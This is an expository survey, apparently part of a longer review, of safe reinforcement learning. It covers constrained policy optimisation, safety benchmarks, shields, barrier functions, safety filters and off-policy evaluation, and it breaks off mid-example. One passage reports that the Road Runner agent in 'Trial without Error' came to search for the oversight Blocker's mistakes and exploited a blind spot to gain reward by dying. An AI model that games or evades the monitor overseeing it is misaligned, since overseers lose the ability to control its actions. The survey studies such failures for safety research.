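PPO-Lagrangian became a standard point of comparison through Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with costs for unsafe behaviour, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI released in 2019. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended it, and compared 16 algorithms across 54 environments. On the tasks with a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% lower costs than PPO and earned 45% less reward. During training, however, its costs were often far above or far below the cost limit. The PID version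 spent less time far above it.

### Checking the cost before the update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to prevent constraint violations. It extends TRPO, the trust-region method that preceded PPO. CPO uses the current batch to predict the safety cost of each nearby policy, then picks the most rewarding one whose predicted cost is within the limit. If no nearby policy meets the limit, it ignores reward and takes the step that reduces the cost the most.

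Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, restate the theorem behind CPO. For undiminished costs, meaning costs not scaled down by 1 − γ, it gives

C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies. The quantity ε is the largest change, in any state, that the new policy's choice of action makes to the expected future cost. With γ at 0.99, δ at 0.01 and ε at 1, the new policy may exceed the budget by 1,400. Like TRPO's bound on the return, this one is too loose to guarantee anything useful.

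CPO also has to estimate costs from a batch of trials. Suppose a policy costs 240 in one trial out of eight and nothing in the others, so its true average of 30 exceeds the budget of 25. About 54% of the time, a batch of 20 trials will contain at most two costly ones, and the measured average will be 24 or less, so the policy will appear to be within budget.

Milosevic and colleagues report that CPO in practice tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it. They blame noisy cost estimates and a constraint that has no influence until the policy is close to the limit. Ji and colleagues add that the mathematical approximations in CPO's updates can occasionally produce a bad policy.

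As a remedy, Milosevic and colleagues propose C-TRPO, which changes how the algorithm measures the distance between policies. The distance grows steeply as the predicted cost nears the limit, so the trust region contains only policies predicted to be safe. With exact costs and a safe starting policy, the learner would never exceed the limit. The practical version has to estimate costs, so it can still exceed the limit. After a violation, it optimizes only for lower cost until the cost is below 80% of the limit.

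They trained C-TRPO and nine other methods for 10 million steps on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each, and added up the excess cost over all updates. Four of the tasks show the range:

| Task | C-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 244 | 1,324 | 1,768 | 11 |
| One-legged robot with a speed limit | 1,056 | 3,568 | 5,910 | 14 |
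| Simple robot moving between goals | 2,460 | 2,532 | 5,136 | 1,215 |
| Car pressing buttons | 6,300 | 6,067 | 22,554 | 12,134 |

C-TRPO went over the safety budget by less in total than CPO on six of the eight tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian went over by more than CPO on all eight. P3O, a version of PPO with a penalty for going over budget, often had the lowest total excess but could be overly conservative, earning a reward of 5.7 on the goal task against 20.9 for C-TRPO. Of the 80 pairings of method and task, only P3O on a walking humanoid had no excess.

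### Final policies in CRAX

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent comparison in *CRAX*, using a benchmark they built that runs entirely on a graphics processor. Their full set of experiments took two weeks, and they estimate that the same experiments would have taken almost a year in Safety-Gymnasium.

CRAX has eight tasks. In three, a simple robot moves between goals, pushes a block or drives in circles while avoiding hazards or boundaries. In two others, a humanoid walks under a speed limit or a low ceiling. In the remaining three, a six-legged robot must keep certain feet off the ground, a two-legged walker must step around hazards, and an arm must reach a target without crossing any hazards. Each task has three levels of difficulty. The humanoid's speed limit, for example, falls from 1.41 to 0.71 metres per second.

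Every method trained for 500 million steps on each of ten random seeds. A result counted as safe if the final policy's average cost per trial was below 25. A method won a task at a given level if it earned the highest reward among the safe results.

| Method | How it handles cost | Wins at levels 1, 2, 3 | Total wins | Safe at levels 1, 2, 3 (%) | Safe overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 25, 12, 0 | 12 |
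| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 88, 38, 25 | 50 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a price | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 88, 100, 100 | 96 |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts a price with a PID controller | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 100, 50, 88 | 79 |
| PPO-Sauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 38, 25, 12 | 25 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty after violations | 2, 3, 3 | 8 | 62, 75, 75 | 71 |
| FOCOPS | Constrains updates within a trust region | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 75, 88, 88 | 83 |
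| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 1, 2, 0 | 3 | 75, 62, 38 | 58 |

PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 23 of 24 cases, and in the other its cost was 25.3. Staying safe lowered its reward. On the hardest version of the goal task, it scored 7.0, while P3O scored 56.0 and was also safe.

P3O's seven failures were small, with costs between 25.2 and 29.0, so it would have counted as safe in every case with a 20% tolerance. Small margins also decided some of the wins. PPO-Lagrangian won the easiest goal task with a reward of 34.3 because FOCOPS, which scored 37.2, exceeded the limit with a cost of 25.1. A method could also win without learning the task. P3O won the hardest six-legged walking task with a reward of 0.1 because none of the safe policies had learned to walk.

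The ranking depends on tuning too. When Tomilin and colleagues tightened PPO's clipping limit from 0.3 to 0.1, the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O on the easiest block-pushing task rose to about 81, from between 25 and 34, which put all three ahead of FOCOPS. Safety costs barely changed, so the safety results are less sensitive to tuning than the count of wins.

Individual trials can go over 25 even when the average cost is below it. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost on the easiest goal task was 24.9, and if its costs were spread evenly around that average, almost half of its trials would have gone over 25.

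### What happened on the way

The table describes policies after training. Tomilin and colleagues also measured the average excess cost during training for four of the methods on the easiest level, and they report it in an appendix as a fraction of the budget. A score of 0.5 means an average excess of half the budget, or 12.5 points.

P3O had the highest excess on every task except circling. On the humanoid with a speed limit, its excess averaged more than the whole budget, although its final policy there was safe, with a cost of 19.3. That run lasted at least 250,000 trials, which would take a physical robot making decisions at the same rate about 87 days of walking.

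PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID also exceeded the humanoid's speed limit during training but finished within it. FOCOPS stayed within the limit throughout, but it barely learned to walk. On the block-pushing and circling tasks, all four methods noticeably exceeded the safety limit, which the researchers attributed to having to discover which behaviours are unsafe. On two of the tasks, no method exceeded the limit, but even PPO without a constraint finished within it, so there was little need for one.

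PPO-PID had less excess than PPO-Lagrangian wherever either had any, as the worked example would suggest. P3O's result is harder to explain, because its totals were low in the experiments by Milosevic and colleagues. The penalty weight is a likely reason for the difference. In CRAX it starts at 0.01 and rises by 10% at a time, so it needs 49 increases to reach 1. Milosevic and colleagues describe P3O as using a weight fixed in advance, which can deter violations from the first update. If this is the reason, the starting weight matters more to the safety of training than the choice of algorithm.

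Learning from camera images makes the problem harder. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) trained six methods on six tasks built on the video game Doom, where the agent sees only a first-person view. PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to the safety limits but did not meet them consistently because its multiplier fluctuated. PPO-PID did better. On the hardest version of a task about collecting health items and avoiding poison, it earned a reward of 13.5 with a safety cost of 5.1, compared with 8.0 and 9.7 for PPO-Lagrangian.

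PPO-PID, the best method in the comparison, learned a dangerous strategy in that task before it learned a safe one. Maps of the agent's movements show that it wandered at random, then found a risky route with high rewards and high costs, then hardly moved, and finally settled on a policy that was rewarding and stayed within the cost budget.

In CRAX, no method learned anything useful from images on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, images lowered rewards and made the cost limit harder to meet.

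### When no violation is acceptable

A budget of 25 is unacceptable if each unit of cost is a collision with a person, but setting the budget to zero breaks the Lagrangian method. Costs are never negative, so a batch can never come in under budget and the multiplier can never fall. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) points out that the outcome then depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value. The agent may behave unsafely if that value is too low and become permanently overcautious if it is too high.

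CPO can fail in a different way, by teaching a robot to avoid a task instead of doing it safely. Suppose a robot must go through a doorway to reach its goal and sometimes hits an obstacle on the other side. The quickest way to reduce collisions is to stop going through the doorway, so CPO's step for reducing collisions teaches the robot to stay out, and the robot never learns to go through and steer around the obstacle.

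At each update, SB-TRPO requires only a fixed share of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region (75% in the main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that, with exact updates and a finite number of states and actions, this leads to the lowest achievable cost and the best reward possible at that cost.

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, giving every other method a cost limit of zero. On a hard version of the goal task, 68% of SB-TRPO's trials were free of violations, against 47% for PPO-Lagrangian. CPO reached 86% and C-TRPO 88%, but both earned negative rewards. SB-TRPO reached 99% on a driving task and 100% on a hopping task with a speed limit. A zero limit is therefore achievable on some tasks, but on the harder ones a useful policy still violated the constraint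 in about a third of its trials. These figures are from the end of training. Wagner and colleagues assume training takes place in simulation and leave safe exploration out of their scope.

They also tested raising the limit from zero to 15. Learners tend to use the violations they are allowed, and for a swimming robot, the share of CPO's trials without a violation fell from 99% to 0.1%, with almost no gain in reward.

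### Wear and catastrophe

Expected-cost limits can be defended on the grounds that many harms add up. Wagner and colleagues accept this defence for wear and the use of resources such as battery charge. Suppose a gearbox can take 100,000 units of wear and the limit allows each trial to add 25 on average. The gearbox will last about 4,000 trials whether every batch averages 25 per trial or the batches swing between 15 and 35, as in the worked example. For this kind of harm the oscillation hardly matters, and PPO-Lagrangian is a sensible choice as long as the average over all of training stays near the budget.

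Safe trials can't make up for a catastrophe, so a designer could try a very small budget, such as 0.001 destroyed rigs per trial. That limit is meaningful, but the multiplier can't enforce it, because the algorithm needs accidents to set the penalty and there shouldn't be any. Even if the policy sits exactly at the limit, 98% of 20-trial batches will contain no accident, and the penalty will drift down after each of those batches. When an accident does happen, the batch average jumps to 0.05, which is 50 times the budget.

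Assigning a cost to near misses can make the learner cautious before its first collision. On the cart-pole rig, the designer could assign a cost to every step the cart spends within 0.2 units of the steel stop, which would give the learner frequent warnings that do no damage. Wagner and colleagues identify the lack of such warnings as one reason perfect safety is hard on the navigation tasks, where the robot usually incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard. But the designer has to know in advance which states lead to a collision, and a fast enough cart can pass through the whole warning zone and hit the stop in its first trial.

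## Can dangerous actions be blocked before they are carried out?

A safety filter checks each action the learner proposes and replaces it if it could lead to failure. Because the filter acts before the command reaches the motor, it can protect even the first trial, whereas a cost budget changes the policy only after the learner has incurred costs. The filter must predict what an action will lead to, and filters differ mainly in where that prediction comes from.

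### Correcting one step ahead

The simplest filters look only at the next step. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built one for machines such as data-centre cooling units, where a few measured quantities must stay under fixed limits. They assume that the next reading depends roughly linearly on the action a:

next reading ≈ c + g·a

Here c is the current reading and g is how strongly the action changes it in the present state. A small neural network, trained on logged steps, estimates g. The filter, which they call a safety layer, then picks the action closest to the proposed one whose predicted reading stays within the limit C. If at most one limit is at stake at a time, a formula gives the answer:

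λ = max(0, (g·a + c − C) / (g·g)),  corrected action = a − λg

Suppose a motor is at 66 degrees, its limit is 70, and each newton of push adds 2 degrees over the next step. If the agent proposes 5 newtons, the predicted temperature is 76, which is 6 degrees over the limit. λ is then 6/2² = 1.5, and the corrected push is 5 − 1.5 × 2 = 2 newtons, which brings the motor to exactly 70. If the agent had proposed 1 newton, λ would be 0 and the push would stay the same.

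The safety layer needs known limits and a log of single steps, which can come from any mixture of controllers. Dalal and colleagues logged 1,000 episodes of random actions for each of four simulated tasks, which involved moving a ball or steering a spaceship between walls. An episode ended when the agent crossed a limit, so collecting the log was not itself safe. They expect that on a real plant, a cautious backup controller would take over at that point.

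They then trained a model-free algorithm with the layer in place and ran an evaluation episode after each training episode. They counted no violations across ten random seeds per task. Without the layer, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation, even when the agent received penalties for going near the walls.

This is a good experimental result but not a guarantee, because the estimate of g can be wrong. Accuracy on held-out data is also a poor guide to safety. When Dalal and colleagues logged episodes that each repeated a single random action, the network's predictions improved but the layer worked less well.

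### Safe now, but unable to stop

A one-step filter also works only if one step is enough time to prevent a failure. Suppose the cart on the cart-pole rig is moving at 2 units per second towards the steel stop at 2.4 units, and can brake at up to 5 units per second squared. Ignoring the pole, it needs 2²/(2 × 5) = 0.4 units to stop. At 50 decisions a second, it covers 0.04 units per step, so a one-step filter allows every push until the cart is about 0.04 units from the stop, which is far too late to brake.

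Dalal and colleagues dealt with inertia by setting limits slightly inside the real ones. A margin of 0.4 units would work here, but a cart moving at 3 units per second needs a margin of 0.9.

The filter therefore has to keep the system in states from which it can still avoid failure, not just states where it hasn't failed yet. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) call a state *viable* if some policy can avoid failure for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. They use a finite number of steps because unbounded random disturbances rule out a guarantee for all time. A robot that has stumbled beyond recovery but not yet hit the ground is safe but not viable, much like the gas turbine that Hans and colleagues called supercritical.

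On the rig, a cart at position x moving outward at speed v is viable only if v ≤ √(10(2.4 − x)). At 2.1 units, for example, the highest viable speed is about 1.7 units per second.

### Shields

If the designer can describe the system with a finite model, a computer can find all the viable states in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out and, when the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

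The algorithm treats the task as a game. The controller sets the valve, the environment picks any flows within the known ranges, and the controller loses if it ever breaks a rule. The algorithm starts with all the states that break no rule and removes each state where every valve setting could lead outside the set. It repeats this until no more states can be removed. The remaining states are the ones from which the controller can stay safe "regardless of the Env actions" (*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, 2022).

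The resulting filter, called a shield, blocks any action that could lead out of this set. It does not let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second could add 6 litres, enough to fill the tank from 94. When the level is low, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could empty the tank. The game had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

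A shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions or let the agent choose freely and replace unsafe choices. If it replaces them, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

The guarantee covers every step and any learner, however badly trained. It holds only if the model includes everything the real system can do, but the model can be rough. The tank's model contains only ranges for the flows and nothing about the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn. But if the inflow could reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could flood the tank. When an observation contradicts the model, the construction counts the game as won, and the shield permits every action from then on.

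Alshiekh and colleagues also tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car trained with a deep Q-network, and the Atari game *Seaquest*. The shielded agents broke none of the specified rules, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. They say the main downside of shielding is that it needs a model, which they argue is unavoidable.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that reduces the work for simulated tasks. It generates the model automatically from a grid-world environment and computes the shield once, before training. For a physical machine, an engineer still has to supply the model.

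### Control barrier functions

Many machines have continuous positions, speeds and forces, which do not fit easily into a finite game. For these, control engineers use a *control barrier function*, h(x), which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the method with cars in mind. The system's state x changes at the rate f(x) + B(x)u, where f describes what the system does on its own and B describes the effect of the action u. The function h qualifies if, in every state, some available action satisfies

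∇h(x)·(f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number the engineer chooses. When h is large, it may fall quickly, but when it reaches zero, it must stop falling. The filter applies whichever action meeting this condition is closest to the proposed one. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) states that a system that starts in the safe set stays in it if this condition holds.

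For the moving cart, a suitable choice is h = 2.4 − x − v²/10, the distance that would be left after braking as hard as possible. With α = 2, the condition becomes u ≤ 5(2h/v − 1), where u is the cart's acceleration. At a speed of 2 units per second, this gives:

| Position of the cart | Distance left after braking, h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | +1 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
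| 1.4 | 0.6 | −2 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −4 |
| 2.0 | 0 | −5 |

The filter first limits acceleration, then requires gentle braking, and requires full braking only at the last viable position. A larger α would make it intervene later. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this behaviour with filters that typically intervene only at the boundary of a precomputed safe set. The drawback is that someone has to construct the barrier function h.

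The engineer also has to know f, B and the motor's limits. If worn brakes limit deceleration to 4 units per second squared, no action meets the condition at a position of 2.0. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests for when an action that satisfies both the safety condition and the motor limits always exists, though only for linear systems.

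A system with a safety filter can stay safe but never finish its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how such a system can come to rest in the wrong place or cycle forever.

A related method works without a model in a setting where actions have no lasting effects. Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025), in *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, tuned the thermal system of an electric vehicle by trying different setpoints, such as target temperatures. Their barrier function grows steeply near the safety limit, and the agent's steps shrink in proportion. The method requires a measurable quantity with a known limit, a setpoint known to be safe, and a controller that brings the system to rest at each new setpoint. It stayed within the safety limit in simulation and came within 2% of the best possible efficiency on a vehicle test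 bench.

### Learning the risk from recorded failures

Writing down a model is much harder when the agent sees only camera images. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a network to estimate risk instead. This network, the safety critic, learns from steps labelled as violations or not:

risk now = 1 after a violation, otherwise γ × (expected risk at the next step)

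With γ = 1, this is the probability that a violation ever occurs. A smaller γ gives more weight to immediate danger. At γ = 0.9, a certain collision 10 steps away gives a risk of 0.35, and one 30 steps away gives a risk of 0.04. With a threshold of 0.1, the filter would react to the first but not the second.

The agent has two policies: a task policy that pursues reward and a recovery policy trained to reduce risk. The recovery policy takes over when the task policy proposes an action whose risk is above the threshold. (SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, switches to a fallback policy that the designer supplies.) The task policy trains on data in which its proposed action replaces the one the robot carried out. Without this relabelling, the task policy can't learn what its proposals lead to, and in the experiments it rarely completed the task.

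The prior knowledge here is a set of recorded failures. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected them on purpose by steering the agent towards obstacles or jerking a robot arm near blocks it could topple. For the block task they used 20,000 recorded steps, although 1,000 were enough for good performance. Failures can sometimes be staged without harm, for example by bumping a wall slowly, but not when the failure is the destruction of a turbine.

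In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. On a surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, it achieved about 3 times as many, though each method was run only three times. Recovery RL still caused violations, and it has no formal safety guarantee because the critic's estimates can be wrong.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic had detected the danger, but either no action could still prevent the violation or the recovery policy wasn't good enough to prevent it. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, since the same warning could be used to call a human.

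### A human with a veto

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human oversee the agent from the start of training. They slowed three Atari games so that the person could watch every frame and replace any catastrophic action before it took effect. The agent also received a penalty for each attempt. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained on the human's decisions, replaced the human for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. The researchers set its threshold low to try to catch every catastrophe, which meant it also blocked some harmless actions.

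The experiment used invented catastrophes: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting the agent's own barriers in *Space Invaders*, and dying on the first level in *Road Runner*. Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the human and then the Blocker in place, there were none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders*, and the agents still played well. The *Pong* Blocker also stopped every attempt by other agents to enter the forbidden zone, including those by an agent previously trained to seek it out.

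*Road Runner* was harder because the agent could raise its score by dying. A death at the right moment let it repeat the first level, where it scored more than on the second. Its exploration therefore became, in effect, a search for the Blocker's mistakes. After 16 million frames, it found that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, a position that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples.

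The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker cut deaths to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent without oversight. That is 50 times fewer, but still about 100 deaths per million frames.

The Blocker also has to stay on permanently. After the agent had mastered *Pong*, its probability of choosing a forbidden action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten, because the network forgot the penalties once it stopped receiving them.

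Human time is a serious obstacle. The *Pong* Blocker needed 120 examples of attempted catastrophes. The agent attempted one about once every 166 observations, and the human spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, so collecting the examples took about 4.4 hours (0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds). If the agent had already been cautious, attempting one only once every 100,000 observations, collecting them would have taken 110 days. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, which agents explore slowly, the estimate was at least a year.

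Saunders and colleagues also chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. If the fatal mistake comes hundreds of frames earlier, the overseer needs to know which states still allow the player to avoid catastrophe, and that takes skill at the task.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) reports that existing systems for robot learning with human help generally rely on an operator to watch, decide when to step in and supply the correction. It trains an intervention agent to do these jobs and keeps human takeover as a backup.

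### A filter that practises inside a model

Saunders and colleagues suggested that an agent with a good model of the world might learn which actions are catastrophic without ever trying them. Eisele and colleagues put a version of this idea into practice in April 2026 with an algorithm called Dyna-SAuR. The designer supplies a definition of failure and some initial data, and the algorithm then repeats five steps:

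1. It trains an ensemble of seven neural networks to predict the next state. Where their combined prediction is too uncertain, it marks the model as unreliable.
2. It trains a filter entirely inside this model. The filter earns 1 point for each step that avoids both failure and unreliable regions, and loses 100 points for entering either. A further penalty discourages it from restricting the agent more than necessary.
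3. It tests the filter in the model and continues training until the filter stops improving.
4. It trains a new control policy on simulated steps and 40,000 real ones, with the filter checking every action.
5. It adds the real steps to its data and returns to step 1. As the data grow, the model becomes reliable in more places, and the next filter can permit more.

On the cart-pole, pushes range from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and the filter outputs a single number that sets the permitted range. An output of 0.75 permits only pushes from 0.5 to 1, so the filter changes a proposed push of −0.3 to 0.5. An output of 0.1 permits pushes from −0.8 to 1.

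The filter learns to survive for many steps, so it approximates viability instead of checking only the next state. With the settings used, it looks about 100 steps ahead. It also treats uncertainty like failure, which is important because a filter that avoided only predicted failures could send the agent into a region where the model wrongly predicts safety.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten random seeds for each. In the first, a cart had to reach a goal to its right while keeping its pole up. In the second, called Walker, a two-legged robot had to walk as fast as possible without tipping over. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once on the cart-pole task. On both tasks it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the three methods it was compared with: PPO-Lagrangian, Infoprop-Dyna (a model-based learner that ignores safety), and a filter trained by direct interaction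 with the simulator.

Among the three methods that considered safety, Dyna-SAuR earned the most reward on the cart-pole and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on Walker. Infoprop-Dyna, which did not consider safety, earned more on both tasks.

Dyna-SAuR expanded its reliable region well on the cart-pole, where the goal lay far outside the initial data. On Walker, which has 17 state variables, the region grew much less and the reward stayed roughly constant. Eisele and colleagues name this slow expansion as a limitation. They also offer no proof that the filter works in the real environment.

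The failure counts exclude failures in the initial data. For the cart-pole, Eisele and colleagues gathered 30,000 steps with a standard balancing controller, adding noise to its actions and replacing every second one with a random push. For Walker, they first trained a reinforcement learning agent to step forward and keep its balance, then used a partly trained version of it, with the same disturbances, to record 4 million steps. The other methods got the same number of steps before the count began, so the comparison is fair.

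On a physical robot, however, those steps would also be real trials. At 50 decisions a second, the cart-pole data would take 10 minutes to collect and the Walker data about 22 hours. During that time, the robot would act randomly half the time, with no learned filter to prevent a fall.

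## Can records of past behaviour show that a new policy is safe to try?

Records give good evidence about a new policy that is similar to the one that produced them. The evidence weakens quickly as the policies diverge, and there is none about actions the old policy never took. Off-policy evaluation means estimating a new policy's performance from data gathered by an old one. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, name robotics, marketing, medicine and public policy as fields that need it, because running a policy just to measure it can be risky, expensive or unethical.

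### Reweighting old trials

Suppose the old policy pushes the cart left or right with equal probability, and the new one would push left 75% of the time. The log then contains too few left pushes to represent the new policy. To correct this, an engineer can count each left push 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times and each right push 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 times. *Importance sampling* does this for a whole trial by multiplying the ratios of all its steps:

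w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_old(a_T|s_T)]

The estimate of the new policy's value is the average of w × G over the recorded trials, where G is a trial's return.

The probability of a trial is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The environment is the same under both policies, so its probabilities cancel in the ratio, and w = P_new(trial) / P_old(trial). The expected value of the estimate is therefore

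Σ P_old(trial) × [P_new(trial) / P_old(trial)] × G = Σ P_new(trial) × G = J(π_new)

so the estimate is unbiased, and nobody needs a model of the cart to compute it. The cancellation works only if P_old is above zero for every trial that the new policy could produce. Many industrial controllers fail this condition because they always choose the same action in the same state.

### Why long trials defeat it

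In the example, the weight for one step is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. Its mean is 1 and its mean square is (1.5² + 0.5²)/2 = 1.25. If the same probabilities apply at every step, the mean square over 50 steps is 1.25⁵⁰, or about 70,000. Even if every trial had a return of exactly 1, the average of 5,000 weighted records would have a standard deviation of about 3.7. Reducing that to 0.1 would take about 7 million records.

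This happens because the old policy hardly ever behaves like the new one for a whole trial. The new policy pushes left at least 38 times in about half of its trials, but the old one does so in about one trial in 6,500. A typical record, with 25 pushes each way, has a weight of 0.00075.

Two refinements make the estimate less noisy, though neither can make up for missing trials. The step-wise version multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, so later choices don't add noise to earlier rewards. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trials, which adds some bias but reduces the variance.

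A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each record. It equals the number of records when all weights are equal and 1 when a single record has all the weight. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.0 from 500 patients for a policy that treats at random, because one patient had about 99% of the total weight. It also cites earlier work in which 2,531 intensive-care admissions gave an effective sample size of 3.33.

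Short trials can have the same problem when some actions are rare. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated policies for prescribing drugs after a stroke, with only two decisions per patient. The effective sample size was about 94, or 0.21% of the 44,894 patients. Rhee traced this to a treatment that doctors gave to only 2.5% of the patients.

### What doubly robust estimation repairs

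An evaluator can also learn a predictor of returns from the records and use it to score the new policy. Such scores vary less, but they are biased if the predictor is wrong. Jiang and Li's *doubly robust* estimator starts from the prediction and uses importance weights only to correct its errors:

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here Q̂ is the predicted action value, V̂ is its average under the new policy, and ρₜ is the ratio for one step.

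In a one-step task where a left push earns 11 and a right push earns 6, a new policy that pushes left 75% of the time has a true value of 9.75. A predictor that wrongly values the left push at 10 estimates the policy's value at 9.

| Recorded push | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Left, reward 11 | 1.5 × 11 = 16.5 | 9 + 1.5 × (11 − 10) = 10.5 |
| Right, reward 6 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 9 + 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 9 |
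| Average | 9.75 | 9.75 |

Both methods correct the predictor's error, but the doubly robust estimates vary much less. They stay unbiased only if the predictor is fitted on different records from those being reweighted.

Jiang and Li tested the new estimator on mountain car, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill. They used 5,000 trials of 100 steps, recorded under a random policy. With a good split of the data, it beat both step-wise and weighted importance sampling for all four policies they evaluated. On a sailing task with 2,500 trials, weighted importance sampling did as well as the new estimator in two of the four cases.

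The method suits mountain car because the car's motion has no randomness. In a random environment, even a perfect predictor cannot predict each outcome exactly, and the importance weights multiply the remaining noise. Jiang and Li proved that if the evaluator assumes nothing about how different histories lead to the same state, no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than theirs has when its predictions are perfect. That minimum variance still includes the squared weights, so the long-horizon problem remains.

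### Testing a policy before releasing it

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned these estimates into a rule for releasing policies. The user chooses a minimum return, usually the old policy's, and an acceptable error rate δ. The algorithm then takes four steps:

1. It puts one fifth of the recorded trials in a training set and the rest in a test set.
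2. It searches the training set for one candidate policy that it expects to pass the test and perform well.
3. It reweights the test trials and computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's expected return.
4. It releases the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the old policy stays in place.

The split matters because a search over many policies will find some that look good by luck. If the algorithm tested two policies on the same data at δ = 5% and released any that passed, its error rate could reach 10%.

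Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to compute the bound. A concentration inequality requires no false assumptions but gives a very conservative bound. A t-test assumes that the average weighted return follows a bell curve, and a bootstrap estimates its distribution by resampling the data. On mountain car, the concentration inequality allowed an improvement after 900 trials, or 400 with a search that limited overfitting. When the algorithm alternated between releasing policies and collecting data, the bootstrap needed as few as 50 trials. They also tested this version on a small grid and on a digital marketing task built from a large company's data, with up to 3,000 episodes. At a permitted error rate of 5%, the algorithm wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time on mountain car and never on the other two tasks.

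The error rate, δ, applies to each round of testing. The original paper put the risk over k rounds at no more than 2δ, but *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. At 5% per round, that bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. The guarantee also assumes that the environment doesn't change, so a year of records from a rig with new brakes can't show that a policy is safe for the same rig with worn ones.

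A tighter estimate makes the test more useful. In a similar test on mountain car, Jiang and Li found that doubly robust estimation led to much larger improvements than importance sampling, which could not approve policies very different from the old one. When they deliberately supplied bad candidates, doubly robust estimation with 5,000 trials was at least as safe as importance sampling at the same confidence setting.

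These bounds concern expected return, so harm requires a separate test. *SNPL* (2025) allows several requirements at once, such as higher reward and no increase in accidents. It returns a new policy only if the lower bound for every requirement is above zero, and otherwise keeps the old one.

### Keeping the old behaviour where data are thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents SPIBB, an algorithm that does not use importance weights. SPIBB counts how often each action was taken in each state in the recorded data. Where the count is below a threshold, it copies the old policy's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

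Their example has one state with four actions:

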